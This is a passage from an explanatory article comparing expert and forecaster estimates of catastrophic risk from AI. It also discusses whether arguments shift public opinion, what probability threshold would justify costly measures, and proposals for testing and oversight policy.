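| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | Long run | 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people, after slow AI progress to 2030 | By 2100 | 2% |
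| The same experts | AI kills over 10% of people, after rapid AI progress to 2030 | By 2100 | 10% |
| Saeri and colleagues' experts, 2026 | Catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities, by the lower threshold | Five years | 21.5% |

The last two rows describe very different dangers, though they look similar. For the much larger disaster, even the forecast that assumes rapid progress is only 1 percent by 2030. The panel also put the risk by 2100 about five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, mainly on the grounds that society would have less time to adapt.

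Estimates from well-known individuals are no easier to compare. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from September 2026, lists p(doom) estimates ranging from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent to Yann LeCun's, which is well below the chance of nuclear war. Some people mean only extinction by p(doom), while others include loss of control. Axios gives the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 10 to 20 percent, but *The Economics of p(doom)* gives it as about 50 percent. Hinton says that anyone who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess".

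### Do the arguments change people's minds?

AI Impacts has tested short arguments for AI risk on members of the American public. Its *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* calls the study a "small and scrappy poll", which the organisers ran in four versions because the first results confused them. According to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, about 570 people took part. When each argument came with counterarguments, more people lowered their estimate of the risk than raised it. Without counterarguments, estimates rose by an average of 1.3 percent. Whether people answered with a text box, a slider or buttons also affected their first estimate and how much they changed it.

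A reader of AI Impacts' account of its study suggested following every counterargument with a reply, to see whether people were responding to the content of the counterarguments or just to the fact that somebody disagreed. Until someone tries this, the study is better evidence about how people answer surveys than about how strong the arguments are. Even a perfect study of persuasion would not show how much people should change their minds.

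An argument can also change someone's estimate without leading them to do anything. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about risks to jobs and children were the most likely to mobilise them. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

### What probability calls for action?

Zoellner calls his estimate of 2 to 20 percent "very low". Several of his readers had similar estimates but drew the opposite conclusion. One wrote that a 2 to 20 percent chance of extinction within a generation would justify mobilising the whole planet as if for total war. Bentham's Bulldog likewise thinks his estimate of 2.6 percent warrants far more effort than the world now makes. A 2 percent chance of killing eight billion people means 160 million deaths in expectation.

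Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, went further in 2023, writing in the *Journal of Democracy* that even "the tiniest probability of a major catastrophe" is unacceptable (quoted in AI Opinions' *What's the risk of AI causing human extinction?*). Taken literally, this standard would rule out every course of action, including giving up technologies that might prevent a catastrophe, because each has some tiny chance of leading to one. A measure should instead be judged by how much it would reduce the risk and what we would give up by adopting it.

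Suppose a measure costs C and removes a share r of the risk of a catastrophe that would cause a loss of L. The measure is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe, p, is greater than C/(r × L). The following figures are invented. Each of eight billion lives is valued at $1 million, so L is $8,000 trillion.

| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Worth its cost if the risk is above |
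|---|---|---|---|
| A research programme on AI safety | $100 billion | 1% | 0.125% |
| A long halt to advanced AI | $100 trillion | 50% | 2.5% |

On these figures, the median superforecaster, at 0.38 percent, and the median AI researcher, at 5 percent, should both support the research programme but disagree about the halt. Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6 percent is just above the threshold for a halt, so a tiny change to one of his guesses would put it below. Superforecasters and experts did agree on the cheaper kind of measure in the 2022 tournament, where both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among threats to humanity.

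Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using such probabilities at all. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways to estimate a risk. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a theory, as astronomers do when they use the laws of physics to predict an asteroid's path, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, but the event is so rare that nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at predicting it. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of such estimates, and should prefer policies that help whether the risk is large or small.

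The evidence from surveys and tournaments mostly supports them. Estimates vary with the wording of the question, weeks of debate barely change them, and accuracy on short-term questions doesn't show whose estimates to trust. This is a strong objection to any expensive policy that makes sense if the risk is 5 percent but not if it is 1 percent. But the objection applies to low estimates as much as high ones, so it gives no reason to treat the risk as negligible. Governments still have to decide what to do, and doing nothing could also turn out badly. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reports critics' concern that speculation about the distant future distracts from harms that AI already does, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

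Acting on a risk does not require believing that catastrophe is likely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 percent. Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let governments block risky training. He also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause.

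People who disagree widely about p(doom) could support much of this. Risk assessments and testing are a small burden compared with the possible loss, and they would produce the kind of evidence that the sceptical forecasters said would change their minds. A government could also decide to block training based on test results for a particular system, without estimating the risk from AI in general. The waiting period is harder to justify to someone who thinks the risk is tiny, because it would delay useful models along with dangerous ones.
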